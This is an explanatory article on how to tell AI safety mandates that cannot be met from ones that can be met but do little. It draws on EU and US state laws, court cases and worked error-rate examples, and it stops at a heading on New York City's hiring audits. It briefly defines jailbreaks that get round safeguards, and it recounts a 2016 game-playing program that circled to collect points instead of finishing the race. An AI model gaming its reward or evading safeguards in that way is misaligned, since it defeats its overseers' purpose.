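# Telling infeasible AI safety mandates apart from feasible but ineffective ones

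## What an AI safety mandate is, and the two ways one can fail

An AI safety mandate is a requirement that a law, regulator or government order places on a developer, platform or user of artificial intelligence to prevent some harm. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) report in *Mapping AI Policy* that US state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025, nearly double the 2024 number, and enacted almost 150. The European Union has put most of its rules into one statute, the AI Act. A mandate can fail in two ways that call for opposite remedies: nobody can do what it demands, or everybody can but the harm continues much as before.

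Rules on marking AI-made content show how much a mandate's wording matters. Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires companies that offer generative AI to mark their systems' output in a form that software can read, so that others can detect that AI generated or altered it. The aim is to let people, and the platforms they use, find out when a picture or text came from a machine. A legislator could pursue that aim with very different wording.

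Suppose a law required providers to ensure that anyone can recognise every text their systems produce as AI-made, whatever happens to it afterwards. No provider could comply. If a user asks a chatbot whether Paris is in France and it answers "Yes", that answer is identical to one a person would type and too short to hold a hidden mark. A longer text can hold one, but a user can remove it by rewriting the text in other words.

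Now suppose the mandate read: "Providers shall attach to every file a note recording that AI made it." Any competent company could comply within weeks. But the note would be stored in the file's metadata, which a screenshot doesn't copy. Anyone spreading a fake photograph to deceive people could remove the note in a second, so the rule would do very little to prevent deception.

A more promising version might read: "Providers of online image generators shall embed in each image a hidden pattern that survives compression and resizing, and large social networks shall check for that pattern and show viewers the result." Engineers can build this. A determined forger could still remove the pattern or use another generator, but many misleading pictures are spread by people who don't bother to do either, and the rule has a fair chance of working on those pictures.

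The real Article 50(2) is more qualified than any of these. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026), a law firm's guide, the technical solutions must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as technically feasible", with allowance for cost, the type of content and the state of the art. Wording like this is a feasibility clause. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the rule, argued in *The AI Act's AI Watermarking Requirement Is a Misstep* (2024) that the required properties are hard to achieve together, because improving one often weakens another. The European Commission's *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (2026) similarly found that no method for text can be interoperable unless providers and regulators first agree on one, and that even a combination of methods leaves openings for an attacker. The clause lets companies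 comply with a duty that might otherwise be infeasible for text, but it is unclear how much the duty still requires if a company can plead that nothing better was feasible.

### Three verdicts, each on a wording

A mandate is *impossible as written* if no one can do what the text literally demands. This may be because the demand is provably impossible, its conditions conflict, necessary information is missing, or there is no known method for meeting it. A mandate is *possible but unlikely to help* if companies can meet it but doing so would do little to reduce the harm it targets. It is *workable* if companies can meet it at a bearable cost and there is good reason to expect it to reduce the harm.

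The division follows from two questions that a group of Stanford lawyers and computer scientists asked about AI proposals. In *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2023) ask whether compliance would address the targeted harm without needlessly making others worse, and whether compliance is technically or institutionally feasible. In a longer article, *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) define technical feasibility as the availability of "consensus" engineering solutions. A mandate that relies on a disputed method fails this test, but it is difficult or premature rather than impossible if the method works well enough to satisfy the statute.

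Institutional feasibility is about whether a government can do its part of a mandate. A licensing scheme, for example, needs an agency, eligibility criteria and test standards, which would take months or years to set up. If companies can perform a duty but no agency has the staff to check it, the duty should usually be classed as unlikely to help rather than infeasible, because a company that cheats faces no penalty.

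All three verdicts apply to a mandate's wording, not to a technology or to regulation in general. One example is the AI literacy duty, which the EU amended in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The AI Act had required companies to ensure, as best they could, that their staff knew enough about AI. The amended Article 4 requires them only to "take measures to support" that knowledge, and explicitly does not require them to guarantee any particular level in any individual. The duty is now clearly not too strict, but it is less clear whether it still does anything, because a company that circulates a short slide deck could argue that it has complied.

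The other example is the new ban on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent. A ban on every system capable of making such images would have covered general-purpose image generators, whose makers cannot rule out all misuse. Legislators limited the ban on providers to systems intended to make such images, and to systems where such output is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome and the provider lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. The wording therefore determines whether makers of the same image generators can comply.

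A verdict on a mandate can also become outdated. Guha and colleagues describe some goals as unachievable "at present" because the technology does not exist, but it may be developed later. Legislators sometimes count on this and write a technology-forcing rule, which deliberately demands what industry cannot yet do so that industry will invent it. A verdict must also name the harm, because the metadata note that fails against a forger may still help a photo editor who wants to know how an honest supplier made a picture.

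### What it costs to confuse them

People who dislike a rule have an incentive to call it impossible, because then they don't have to defend the harm it would prevent. Even a careful warning about feasibility can be stretched to serve this purpose. Guha and colleagues warned in 2023 that a watermarking requirement in a Senate framework might not yet be feasible for text. If that warning were shortened to "watermarking does not work", it would also defeat a rule for images, where there is less technical dispute. The public would then lose a useful measure without noticing, because statistics don't show which harms a missing rule would have prevented.

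An ineffective rule does harm because it looks like protection. Guha and colleagues give the example of audits: if the standards are malleable and auditors serve the interests of the companies that pay them, audits "may simply act as rubber stamps". The legislature then considers the matter settled, and companies spend on paperwork what they might have spent on safety. Critics also have a harder job, because they must argue against an existing law that everyone obeys. An ineffective rule probably lasts longer than an infeasible one, because an infeasible rule provokes complaints.

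A rule that no company can follow puts every company in breach. The AI Act allows fines on providers of general-purpose models of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). If no provider could fulfil a duty backed by such a fine, the regulator would have a case against every company on the market and could choose which cases to bring. Good conduct would not protect companies, so they could only try to avoid attention. A developer that candidly reported its shortfalls would be easier to prosecute than one that filed confident documents.

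Legislators can get out of this by amending or postponing the mandate. In July 2026 the EU postponed its duties for "high-risk" AI systems because the technical standards explaining how to meet them were late, as were the national authorities. The start date moved from 2 August 2026 to December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. Companies had lacked the information they needed to comply with confidence, though the duties were not inherently impossible. New York did something similar. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the state's RAISE Act in December 2025, she objected that the bill "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) recounts. A few months later she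 signed a replacement text modelled on California's law.

### Models, safeguards and errors

Judging a mandate's wording requires some technical vocabulary. A *model* is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers, called *weights*, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model.

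*Frontier models* are the most capable of their time. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* counts a model as frontier if its training, including later fine-tuning, used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The Act places heavier duties on "large" frontier developers, which had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same two thresholds.

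A developer can release a model in two main ways. In a *hosted* release, the weights stay on the developer's own computers and users reach the model through a website or a programming interface. The developer can then watch for misuse, add safeguards, suspend accounts or withdraw the model. In an *open-weight* release, the developer publishes the weights, and anyone can run and alter a copy. The developer cannot recall those copies, and a user with modest skills can train away their safeguards. Both state statutes define "deploy" as making a model available to others for use, modification or copying, which covers both kinds of release. A duty that applies to deployment may therefore be easy for one developer to meet and impossible for another. The EU's ban on sexual images takes this difference into account. Under its recital 12, what counts as a reasonable correction after misuse depends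 on how the provider released the system, and the recital gives open-source releases as an example.

One common safeguard is the *classifier*, a smaller automated system that sorts requests or outputs into categories such as allowed and blocked. Developers also train the model itself to refuse certain requests. A *jailbreak* is a way of prompting a model to do what these safeguards should prevent, and a *universal* jailbreak elicits a whole class of harmful behaviour instead of a single answer. A law can require a developer to make jailbreaks rarer and harder to carry out, or it can impose the much stronger requirement that none succeed, as in the demand that Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 resist every jailbreak.

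An *evaluation* is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. Testers might check whether it can find flaws in software, or whether it deceives its users when it would benefit from doing so. Finding a problem is strong evidence that it exists, but finding none is weaker evidence that the model is safe, because it shows only that these testers, with these methods, did not find one.

There are two main techniques for marking content. A *watermark* is a hidden pattern in the content that a detector with the right key can recognise. Developers can train a model to produce the pattern as it generates, or add it to the finished output. *Metadata* is information stored with a file, and a *content credential* is signed metadata, in the C2PA format, that records how the file was made. The signature makes a forged credential easy to spot, but it does not stop anyone from deleting a genuine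 one. Orrick reports that the EU's code of practice on marking calls for both digitally signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark.

Detectors and classifiers make two kinds of error. A school might test a detector of AI-written essays on 1,000 essays by students and 200 by a chatbot. If it flags 20 of the students' essays, those are *false positives*, and its false positive rate is 2 percent. If it misses 60 of the chatbot's essays, those are *false negatives*, and its false negative rate is 30 percent. The school can make the detector stricter to catch more chatbot essays, but it will then wrongly accuse more students. The same tradeoff applies to a classifier that blocks dangerous chemistry questions, where a false positive can keep a student from getting help with homework. A mandate that limits only one of these errors is easy to satisfy but ineffective, because a detector can avoid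 all false negatives by flagging everything, or all false positives by flagging nothing.

### The laws and their status in December 2026

Eight texts come up repeatedly in the dispute over AI mandates. Two are voluntary codes of practice that companies can follow as a way of meeting the AI Act, but signing one does not by itself establish compliance.

- EU AI Act: in force since 1 August 2024 and applying in stages. In the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the transparency rules of Article 50 start on 2 August 2026, with a deadline of 2 December 2026 for marking by systems already on the market.
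- EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice: voluntary, published in July 2025, for providers of general-purpose models, whose duties began on 2 August 2025 and which the Commission has been able to fine since 2 August 2026.
- EU Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content: also voluntary. Independent experts drew it up, and the Commission published it on 10 June 2026, as Munch (2026) notes in *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*.
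- California SB 53, on frontier models: signed in September 2025 and in force since 1 January 2026.
- California SB 942, on marking and detecting AI content: signed in September 2024. An amendment of 2025 moved its start from 1 January to 2 August 2026.
- New York RAISE Act, on frontier models: Governor Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).
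- Illinois SB 315, on frontier models: signed on 6 July 2026 and effective from 1 January 2027. The duties to publish a safety framework and undergo audits wait until 1 January 2028, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains.
- California SB 1047, an earlier frontier-model bill that included a shutdown duty: Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, and it never took effect.

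## When a requirement is impossible

Judging a mandate impossible as written requires establishing exactly what the text demands and what prevents compliance. Disputes over AI rules tend to skip the first step. For example, a trade association may say that nobody can comply while the bill sponsor's engineer says that anyone could, because the association assumes the rule must be met in every case and the engineer assumes that most cases are enough.

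### Rewriting the demand

It helps to rewrite the requirement as one sentence that specifies who must do what, for how many cases, to what standard, against what adversary and by when. Suppose a legislature orders AI companion apps to keep children out. On one reading, every provider must ensure that nobody under 18 ever uses its app. No provider can do that, because a parent can hand a child an unlocked phone. On another reading, each provider must, by the end of 2027, check new users' ages with a method that lets through at most one child in twenty in independent tests. Whether providers can do that depends on engineering and money. Specifying who must act may also show that the bill addresses the wrong company, since a phone's maker often knows more about its owner's age than an app provider does.

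Whether a requirement is possible often depends on how many cases must succeed. If a rule covers "all" cases, one failure is a breach. If it covers "most", someone has to count the failures. A "reasonable efforts" standard applies to what the company did, not to the outcome, so a company can comply even if some children still gain access.

Drafters most often forget that some people will try to evade the rules. The survey *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) covers classifiers that detect AI training from power draw, network traffic and similar signals. In cooperative settings, such classifiers have told AI training apart from other computing with 95 percent accuracy across ten model architectures, but nobody has systematically tested them on customers who disguise their work. A law that makes cloud companies spot large training runs is therefore realistic for catching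 customers who forgot to file a form, but unproven against those who are hiding something.

Most statutes leave some of these points open, so an honest analyst writes out the plausible readings and judges each one. Courts usually prefer a reading that somebody can obey.

### What can stand in the way

Once the demand is clear, the next step is to name the obstacle. There are five, and they differ in what could remove them.

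| Obstacle | A demand that runs into it | What could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| A mathematical proof | A one-page summary that predicts every output of any model | A change in the wording |
| Two conditions that cannot both hold | A detector that never misses a fake and never flags a genuine picture, when some fakes are identical to genuine ones | Relaxing one of the conditions |
| Information that does not exist | A list of all the works behind an old model whose maker kept no records | Applying the duty to future models only |
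| No known method yet | Chips that count training operations and resist tampering by a government | Research, perhaps |
| A known method at a high price | A human check of every document in a training set | Money, or a cheaper method |

When a requirement has been proven impossible, conflicts with another requirement or depends on historical records that don't exist, engineering cannot solve the problem, and only the legislator can, by changing the text. When a requirement is impossible because no method exists for meeting it, research may supply one, so the verdict should be dated. A mandate that is very expensive to meet is not impossible, though it may be unworkable.

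Requirements that sound harmless can conflict. Suppose a credit-scoring law requires a system to treat two groups equally in three ways. It must catch the same share of future defaulters in each group, the people it flags must be real defaulters equally often, and it must wrongly flag the same share of people who would have repaid. Each group has 100 applicants, of whom 50 would default in group A and 20 in group B. Suppose the system catches 80 percent of defaulters in both groups, and 80 percent of the people it flags are real defaulters. In group A it catches 40 and flags 50, so it wrongly flags 10 of the 50 good borrowers, or 20 percent. In group B it catches 16 and flags 20, so it wrongly flags 4 of the 80 good borrowers, or 5 percent. As long as the groups default at different rates, the system can meet all three requirements only if it never flags a good borrower. Guha and colleagues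 cite a theorem of this kind by Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, and warn that goals such as fairness have several technical meanings that conflict with each other.

### A proof about explanations

Many proposals call for AI systems that people can understand. Rao (2025) sets out a mathematical limit on such demands in *The Limits of AI Explainability*. Rao treats a model as a function from inputs to outputs, and an explanation as a second function that gives nearly the same outputs but is simple enough for a person to grasp. Rao measures simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes a function.

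The core of the proof is an argument by contradiction. Suppose an explanation much simpler than the model matched it on every input. The explanation's program would then compute the same function as the model. But the model's complexity is defined as the length of the shortest program that computes it, so no shorter program can exist. Any explanation significantly simpler than the model must therefore give a different answer on at least one input.

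Rao derives a feasibility bound from this. For a given model, κ(δ) is the lowest complexity an explanation can have while keeping its error within δ. A law that demands explanations of complexity at most k and error at most δ is infeasible for that model whenever k < κ(δ). If a credit model's shortest program runs to ten million bits, nobody can comply with a law that requires a one-page explanation (about 20,000 bits) that reproduces every decision. If the law tolerates a wrong answer on one application in twenty, κ falls and a page may be enough. Rao also states the result as a trilemma: no regulatory framework can pursue unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand and negligible error all at once.

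The trilemma is weaker than it sounds because the proof guarantees only one mismatch, which may well be negligible among billions of possible applications. Rao concludes that the error is too large by measuring the worst case, where a single bad mismatch counts in full, but a law could measure the average instead. A regulator also cannot determine κ for a real model, because there is no general way to compute Kolmogorov complexity. Someone can show that a demand is feasible by producing an explanation that meets it, but it is much harder to show that a demand with some tolerance for error is infeasible.

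The result also depends on what counts as an explanation. Rao's kind of explanation is a simplified copy of the whole model, but someone refused a loan wants to know what decided their own case. Rao finds that explaining a model's behaviour near a single input takes far less complexity than explaining all of it. So a law requiring "full explainability" of every AI system, in terms a layperson can follow, would be impossible to meet as written. Rao suggests that Article 13 of the EU AI Act, which requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret their output, may have the same problem when combined with the Act's accuracy requirement. That seems too strong, because the article requires only sufficient transparency and sets no error level that an explanation must meet.

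Guha and colleagues raise more practical objections to a rule that every AI system must explain its predictions. Existing explanation methods work poorly on modern systems, experts disagree about which methods are sound, and requiring explanations may reduce accuracy. These problems are serious today, but research could ease all of them.

### Missing information: California's AB 412

Assembly Member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 412 in 2025 so that artists and writers could find out whether developers had trained generative AI on their work. According to a California Assembly analysis, an early version required developers to document and disclose any registered copyrighted works in their training data. This meant that every covered developer had to identify every registered work, with no allowance for misses.

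The information needed for such a list does not exist. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2026), a digital-rights group, explained why in a letter to a Senate committee. A single website may hold millions of posts and photographs with no reliable copyright information. Only some of the pictures on a photo-sharing site may be registered with the Copyright Office. Publishers can register magazines and photographs in groups, with little detail on the individual items, and an owner can register a work after the developer has searched. EFF added in a blog post that the office has no machine-readable list of copyrighted works to search.

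Supporters answered at a hearing on 8 June 2026, transcribed in CalMatters' *Senate Standing Committee on Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection* (2026). Tim Friedlander, president of the National Association of Voice Actors, called this a supply chain issue and pointed out that California expects its aerospace industry to track billions of parts. Ben Zhao, a computer scientist at the University of Chicago, testified that the technology for finding duplicate or very similar files is well known and sold by storage companies such as Dell and HP, and he gave the committee a working implementation. Adam Eisgrau of Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, replied that a fingerprint must both identify a work uniquely and tolerate changes to it, so it will always produce some false matches and miss some real ones.

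Each side had a point about a different duty. Zhao's software can check whether a dataset contains a particular file, but only if somebody already has that file. It cannot identify the owner of an unlabelled photograph. Aircraft parts are traceable because manufacturers number and record them from the start, and nobody did that for the web pages that developers collected. The comparison therefore supports a duty to keep records for future models much better than a duty to reconstruct where past data came from.

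At the same hearing, Bauer-Kahan accepted amendments that deleted the catalogue. The version that the California Senate Judiciary Committee (2026) analysed two weeks later required developers only to answer requests. When a rights owner sent in registration numbers, the developer would have 30 days to search for copies or close variants and list what it found. It would search the datasets and other records it maintained that were reasonably likely to hold the answer. A developer that failed to comply would owe at least $1,000 per violation, with each late day counting as a new one, although Bauer-Kahan also agreed to give developers 30 days' notice to fix violations.

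BSA, the software industry's lobby, still called this impossible. Its *AB 412 Asks Every Company That Uses AI to Answer an Impossible Question* (2026) objects that a registration number leads to a title, an author and a date, but not to the work itself, so the developer has nothing to compare with its data. This was a real gap. YouTube's Content ID has matched uploads against copyrighted material for years, but it uses reference files that the owners supply. The bill let developers ask for further information they reasonably needed, but did not let them require a copy in a form suitable for training. A low-resolution image might have been enough for a match, though the bill did not specify which samples a developer could insist on.

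BSA's other complaint, that many training records no longer exist, is weaker against the June wording, because a developer had to search only what it maintained. Its complaint that one request could name hundreds of thousands of works concerns cost, and a cap would have addressed it. The early AB 412 was impossible to comply with as written because developers lacked the information they needed. The June version was possible to comply with, though burdensome and unclear in places. The Senate's appropriations committee held the bill on 13 August 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA AB412*, and never sent it to a floor vote.

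### What the law means by "feasible"

Lawyers dealt with impossible requirements long before computers existed. The Roman jurist Celsus wrote that there is no obligation to do the impossible, and common lawyers have a similar maxim, *lex non cogit ad impossibilia*, which means "the law does not compel impossible things."

In *The Morality of Law* (1964), the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller explains why laws should not demand the impossible. He imagines a King Rex who fails to make law in eight ways. One is to command what his subjects cannot do, such as by making it a crime to cough or sneeze in his presence. Fuller recognizes that someone might defend such commands as a way to bring out people's best, as a good teacher asks for more than pupils can manage. But the teacher can praise a pupil who gets halfway. An official must either punish a citizen for failing to do the impossible,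 which is unjust, or ignore the violation, which teaches everyone that they need not take the law seriously. Fuller also concedes that no sharp line separates the impossible from the extremely difficult, and that ideas of what is possible change over time.

American judges have drawn this line mostly by interpreting the word "feasible". In *American Textile Manufacturers Institute v. Donovan* (1981), textile companies challenged a federal limit on cotton dust, which causes a lung disease. The statute required the government to protect workers "to the extent feasible", and the companies argued that officials therefore had to weigh costs against benefits. The Supreme Court consulted dictionaries and held that "feasible" means capable of being done. Officials had to show that the industry could meet the limit and stay in business, but not that the gain in health was worth the expense.

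That reading makes a feasibility clause more demanding than it looks, because companies must do as much as they can. "Reasonable" is less demanding, since a company can argue that an available safeguard costs too much for the good it does. The feasibility clause in the EU's marking duty is also less demanding than the American one, because it expressly mentions cost. If a legislator writes "feasible" without saying whether cost counts, that decision is left to a court.

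Courts have also accepted rules that require more than industry can currently do. In a 1980 case on workplace lead, the federal appeals court in Washington let the government set limits that would push companies to develop new controls. The government had to show a reasonable possibility that the typical firm could meet the limit in most of its operations, so a single factory could not defeat the rule by showing that it would struggle to comply.

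### The exhaust limits of 1970

The best-known technology-forcing rule is in the US Clean Air Act of 1970. Congress ordered carmakers to cut hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide in the exhaust of new cars by 90 percent from 1970 levels by the 1975 model year, and to cut nitrogen oxides by 90 percent from 1971 levels by the 1976 model year. No car on the market came close to meeting these limits. Lee Iacocca, then an executive at Ford, warned that the bill could bring car production to a halt.

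Congress had let carmakers ask the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for a one-year delay if they could show that they had tried in good faith and that the technology was not available. The law also provided for an independent opinion from the National Academy of Sciences, which reported in early 1972 that the technology needed for 1975 did not yet exist. EPA refused the delay anyway. In *International Harvester v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), a federal appeals court sent the decision back, partly because a needless delay would mean somewhat dirtier air for a year, while a wrong refusal might shut down a large part of the industry. EPA then granted the one-year delay but set interim limits.

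In the autumn of 1974 carmakers began selling 1975 models, most of them with catalytic converters, which turn the pollutants into less harmful gases as the exhaust passes over a coating of precious metal. Lead ruins the coating, so the converters worked only because EPA also made large petrol stations sell unleaded fuel. Congress postponed the full limits twice more. The hydrocarbon limit took effect with 1980 models and the carbon monoxide limit, with some waivers, with 1981 models. Congress relaxed the nitrogen oxide limit from 0.4 to 1.0 gram per mile, and the original limit took effect only in the mid-1990s.

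So the carmakers were wrong that they could not meet the limits, but largely right about the timing. The case is strong evidence against taking an industry's word that a method will not arrive, especially since independent experts had agreed in 1972 that it had not arrived yet. It is not evidence against a proof of impossibility, because Congress had not asked for anything chemically impossible, such as a car that burned gasoline without producing carbon dioxide. The chemistry of the converter was known by the 1950s, and the engineers had to make it durable and cheap.

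Rules meant to force new technology do not always work on schedule. In 1990, California required 2 percent of the cars that large carmakers would sell there in 1998 to produce no exhaust. Batteries improved too slowly, and the state dropped the 1998 deadline in 1996.

### Sorting honest objections from convenient ones

Legislators can seldom tell at first which kind of objection they are hearing. The technology analyst Benedict Evans (2023), in *When tech says 'no'*, argues that an industry's "no" can mean three things: we don't like it, it will do serious damage that you haven't understood, or we actually can't do it. His example of dislike is the EU rule that online marketplaces must offer an appeal to the people they ban, which companies find annoying but can live with. His example of damage is California's 2019 law on gig workers, which reclassified so many freelancers as employees that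 the state had to rush through exemptions for more than a hundred professions. His example of inability is the demand for encryption that only one's own police can break. Evans notes that because every industry always objects, policymakers discount every "no" as bargaining, including the true ones.

One of Evans's examples shows how hard it is to tell these cases apart. Canada told Google and Meta to pay newspapers for links to their stories, and both companies said they would remove news instead. Evans thought the government had mistaken a real warning for a bluff. Meta did block news in Canada, but Google agreed within months to pay about 100 million Canadian dollars a year.

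When someone claims that a requirement cannot be met, it also matters who is unable to meet it. The obstacle may be institutional. Guha and colleagues, for example, wrote in 2024 that no American agency was well placed or funded to conduct AI audits. Funding would fix that, and companies cannot cite the lack of an auditor as proof that the tests are impossible.

Two works from 2026 try to replace the yes-or-no dispute with grades. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) covers the institutional side. It scores countries' AI policies on criteria that include whether the responsible bodies can carry out their commitments, and ties each score to a specific provision. The scores are based on the written policies, so a high score does not mean that enforcement works.

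Ansari grades the technology itself, on a scale adapted from engineers' readiness levels for new equipment. A control is "currently deployable" if working prototypes or production systems exist, "near-term" if it needs engineering but no basic research, "requires R&D" if it is plausible but has no working prototype, and "speculative" if it is only a concept. Among 20 ways of governing AI through hardware, using cloud companies' billing records is currently deployable. Tamper-resistant meters on chips require R&D, and Ansari relays an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for wide deployment. A law requiring such meters everywhere next year would be impossible as written, but with a deadline in the mid-2030s it would be a technology-forcing rule.

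Ansari also argues that the chips only need to reveal tampering, as nuclear inspectors' seals do, rather than be tamper-proof. That changes the standard in the rewritten sentence from one that may never be met to one closer to what engineers could achieve.

The charge that companies plead impossibility to escape regulation has precedent. In the early 1960s American carmakers told California that they could not fit its first exhaust controls before the 1967 models. In 1964 the state approved four devices from independent manufacturers, and the carmakers then found that they could equip their 1966 models. In 1969 the Justice Department sued them for conspiring to hold back pollution controls, and they settled without admitting guilt.

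Motive alone is weak evidence against a claim, though, because a self-interested claim can be true, and EFF, which develops no AI models for sale, raised much the same objection to AB 412 as the software lobby did. How much we have to trust the claimant depends on the obstacle. Anyone with the training can check a proof or a conflict between conditions, and an outsider with access can check whether records exist. But claims that no method is in sight, or that one would cost too much, rest on what a company's own engineers know, and the carmakers made both. The 1970 statute is still a good model for handling such claims because it required companies to prove that they had tried, called for an outside opinion, and allowed a delay instead of an exemption.

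An easier test is to ask objectors to propose wording they could meet. A company facing a real obstacle can usually identify it. BSA could do so on AB 412, since letting developers ask for a sample of each work would have answered its objection about registration numbers. A company that objects in the same words after each amendment probably just dislikes the rule.

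## When a possible requirement is unlikely to help

If companies can meet a requirement, the next question is how much harm it would prevent. Few people can judge that all at once, so it is easier to go through the rule stage by stage and count the harmful cases missed at each one.

### Following the harm through the rule

Suppose criminals use cloned voices to phone elderly people, pose as a grandchild in jail and ask for bail money. A legislature orders voice-cloning services to screen customers' scripts and report suspicious ones to a police unit, which can warn the victim's bank. Here is what might happen to 1,000 such frauds.

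| Question | Share | Frauds left |
|---|---|---|
| Does the fraud involve a service the rule covers? | 0.6 | 600 |
| Does that service comply? | 0.8 | 480 |
| Does the screening work on someone trying to fool it? | 0.5 | 240 |
| Does anyone act on the report in time? | 0.3 | 72 |

The rule stops 72 of the 1,000 frauds, because 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.3 is about 7 percent. The numbers are invented, but the pattern is common. No single share looks very low, and the bill's sponsor could truthfully say that most of these frauds run through covered services and most of those services comply.

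Since the shares multiply, the smallest usually offers the most room for improvement. Perfect compliance would raise the total from 72 frauds to 90, while a police unit that acted on 60 percent of reports would raise it to 144. The legislature would therefore do better to hire detectives than to pursue the remaining noncompliant services.

The shares aren't independent. Fraudsters can choose their tools after they hear about the law. If half of those using covered services switched to an open-weight model on their own computers, the total would fall to 36, and the ones who switched would probably be the busiest. Dependence can also help, since services may report more carefully when they see the police using their reports. The multiplication is exact only if each share is measured on the cases left after the previous stage, so a screening tool's laboratory score is the wrong number for the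 third row. The chain also leaves out anyone who gives up fraud on hearing that services screen scripts.

Much of the argument about AI rules concerns the first row. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* reports critics' view that rules aimed at models, rather than the products built with them, do little to prevent harm, and finds many of the criticisms compelling. Guha and colleagues give the example of a 2023 MIT class that asked students without scientific training to find out whether chatbots could help them cause a pandemic. Within an hour, the chatbots had suggested four candidate pathogens and explained how to make them from synthetic DNA. Proposals to license or halt large language models drew on reports like this one. But Guha and colleagues found that browsing Wikipedia gave substantially similar pointers, and suggested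 that controls on laboratories and suppliers of raw materials might do more.

Their comparison involved the chatbots of 2023. Models are far more capable now, so a rule on chatbots may well cover a larger share of the danger than it would have then. But it is still useful to ask, as they did, how much of the harm would remain if the regulated product disappeared.

### Rare harms and false alarms

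Some rules depend on picking out a few bad items among many good ones. These can disappoint even when the detector is excellent.

Imagine a platform that receives 100,000 uploads, of which 100 are illegal, or one in 1,000. Its detector catches 99 percent of the illegal uploads and wrongly flags 1 percent of the legal ones. It therefore flags 99 illegal uploads and 999 legal ones. Of the 1,098 flags, only 99 are right, which is about 9 percent. The general formula, for a harm with frequency *p*, a detector that catches a share *s* of bad items and a false positive rate *f*, is

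share of flags that are right = *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Statisticians call the frequency *p* the base rate, and people tend to forget it. If one upload in ten were illegal, about 92 percent of the same detector's flags would be correct. A legislator therefore learns very little from a vendor's claim of "99 percent accuracy." If one upload in 1,000 were illegal, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.1 percent before even half the flags were correct.

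Whether 9 percent is good enough depends on what happens to the flagged uploads. If a person checks each one, the detector works well, because reviewers read only about 1 percent of all uploads and find nearly all the illegal ones. If the law requires automatic deletion or a report to the police, the platform would delete or report 999 innocent uploads for every 99 illegal ones. Human review is also harder on a large platform. At 100 million uploads a day, the detector would flag more than a million daily, and the platform would need very many reviewers to keep up.

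A second detector would help a great deal if its mistakes were independent of the first one's. Running it on the 1,098 flagged uploads would then leave about 98 illegal and 10 legal ones. But detectors built on similar data tend to make similar mistakes, so the actual gain is smaller. A drafter who wants a detection rule to work should set a maximum false positive rate based on how often the harm occurs, and say who checks the flags.

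### Rules that aim at a stand-in

Legislators often regulate something easy to measure in place of the harm itself. A speed limit of 55 miles per hour is easier to enforce than an order to drive safely, though some people drive dangerously at 50. Such a proxy can later stop serving the law's purpose. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the think tank LawAI, calls this failure misspecification. The term comes from AI research, where designers sometimes reward a program for the wrong thing. In 2016, researchers at OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points. Instead of finishing the race, it drove in circles to collect bonuses, crashing into other boats.

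One of LawAI's legal examples is the American export control on supercomputers. In the 1990s the government wanted to keep powerful computers away from countries that might use them to design missiles or nuclear weapons. It defined a supercomputer by the number of operations it could theoretically perform per second, and in 1991 set the threshold at 195 million. Ordinary computers soon caught up. Officials raised the threshold to 1,500 million in 1994 and kept raising it, three times in 2000 alone, until it reached 85,000 million. By then the number hardly mattered, because engineers had learned to link cheap computers into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers, so a buyer could stay under any limit and still get the computing power. The government still kept the measure until 2006.

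The frontier-model laws of Illinois and New York also use 10²⁶ training operations as a stand-in for dangerous ability. LawAI points out that a fixed amount of computing gets cheaper while developers learn to do more with it. Between 2017 and 2021, the cost of training a simple image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on a standard test fell from $1,000 to $5. A computing threshold will therefore tend to catch more and more ordinary models while missing dangerous ones trained with less computing. The revenue test in both states exempts small companies from the heavier duties, but it doesn't address dangerous models trained below the threshold.

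LawAI recommends that legislators write a rule's purpose into its text, schedule reviews and let agencies update the numbers quickly. It admits that there is little evidence on whether purpose clauses work and that agencies often treat reviews as a formality. Quick updates have a better record. After the US restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, Nvidia altered its chips to fit under the limits, and the Commerce Department closed the gap a year later with a rule that took effect within a week. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, in Issues in Science and Technology, finds such updates insufficient because people will start working around the new measure too. It argues that regulators should design oversight to detect when its own measures are becoming less effective.

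### New York City's audits of hiring software

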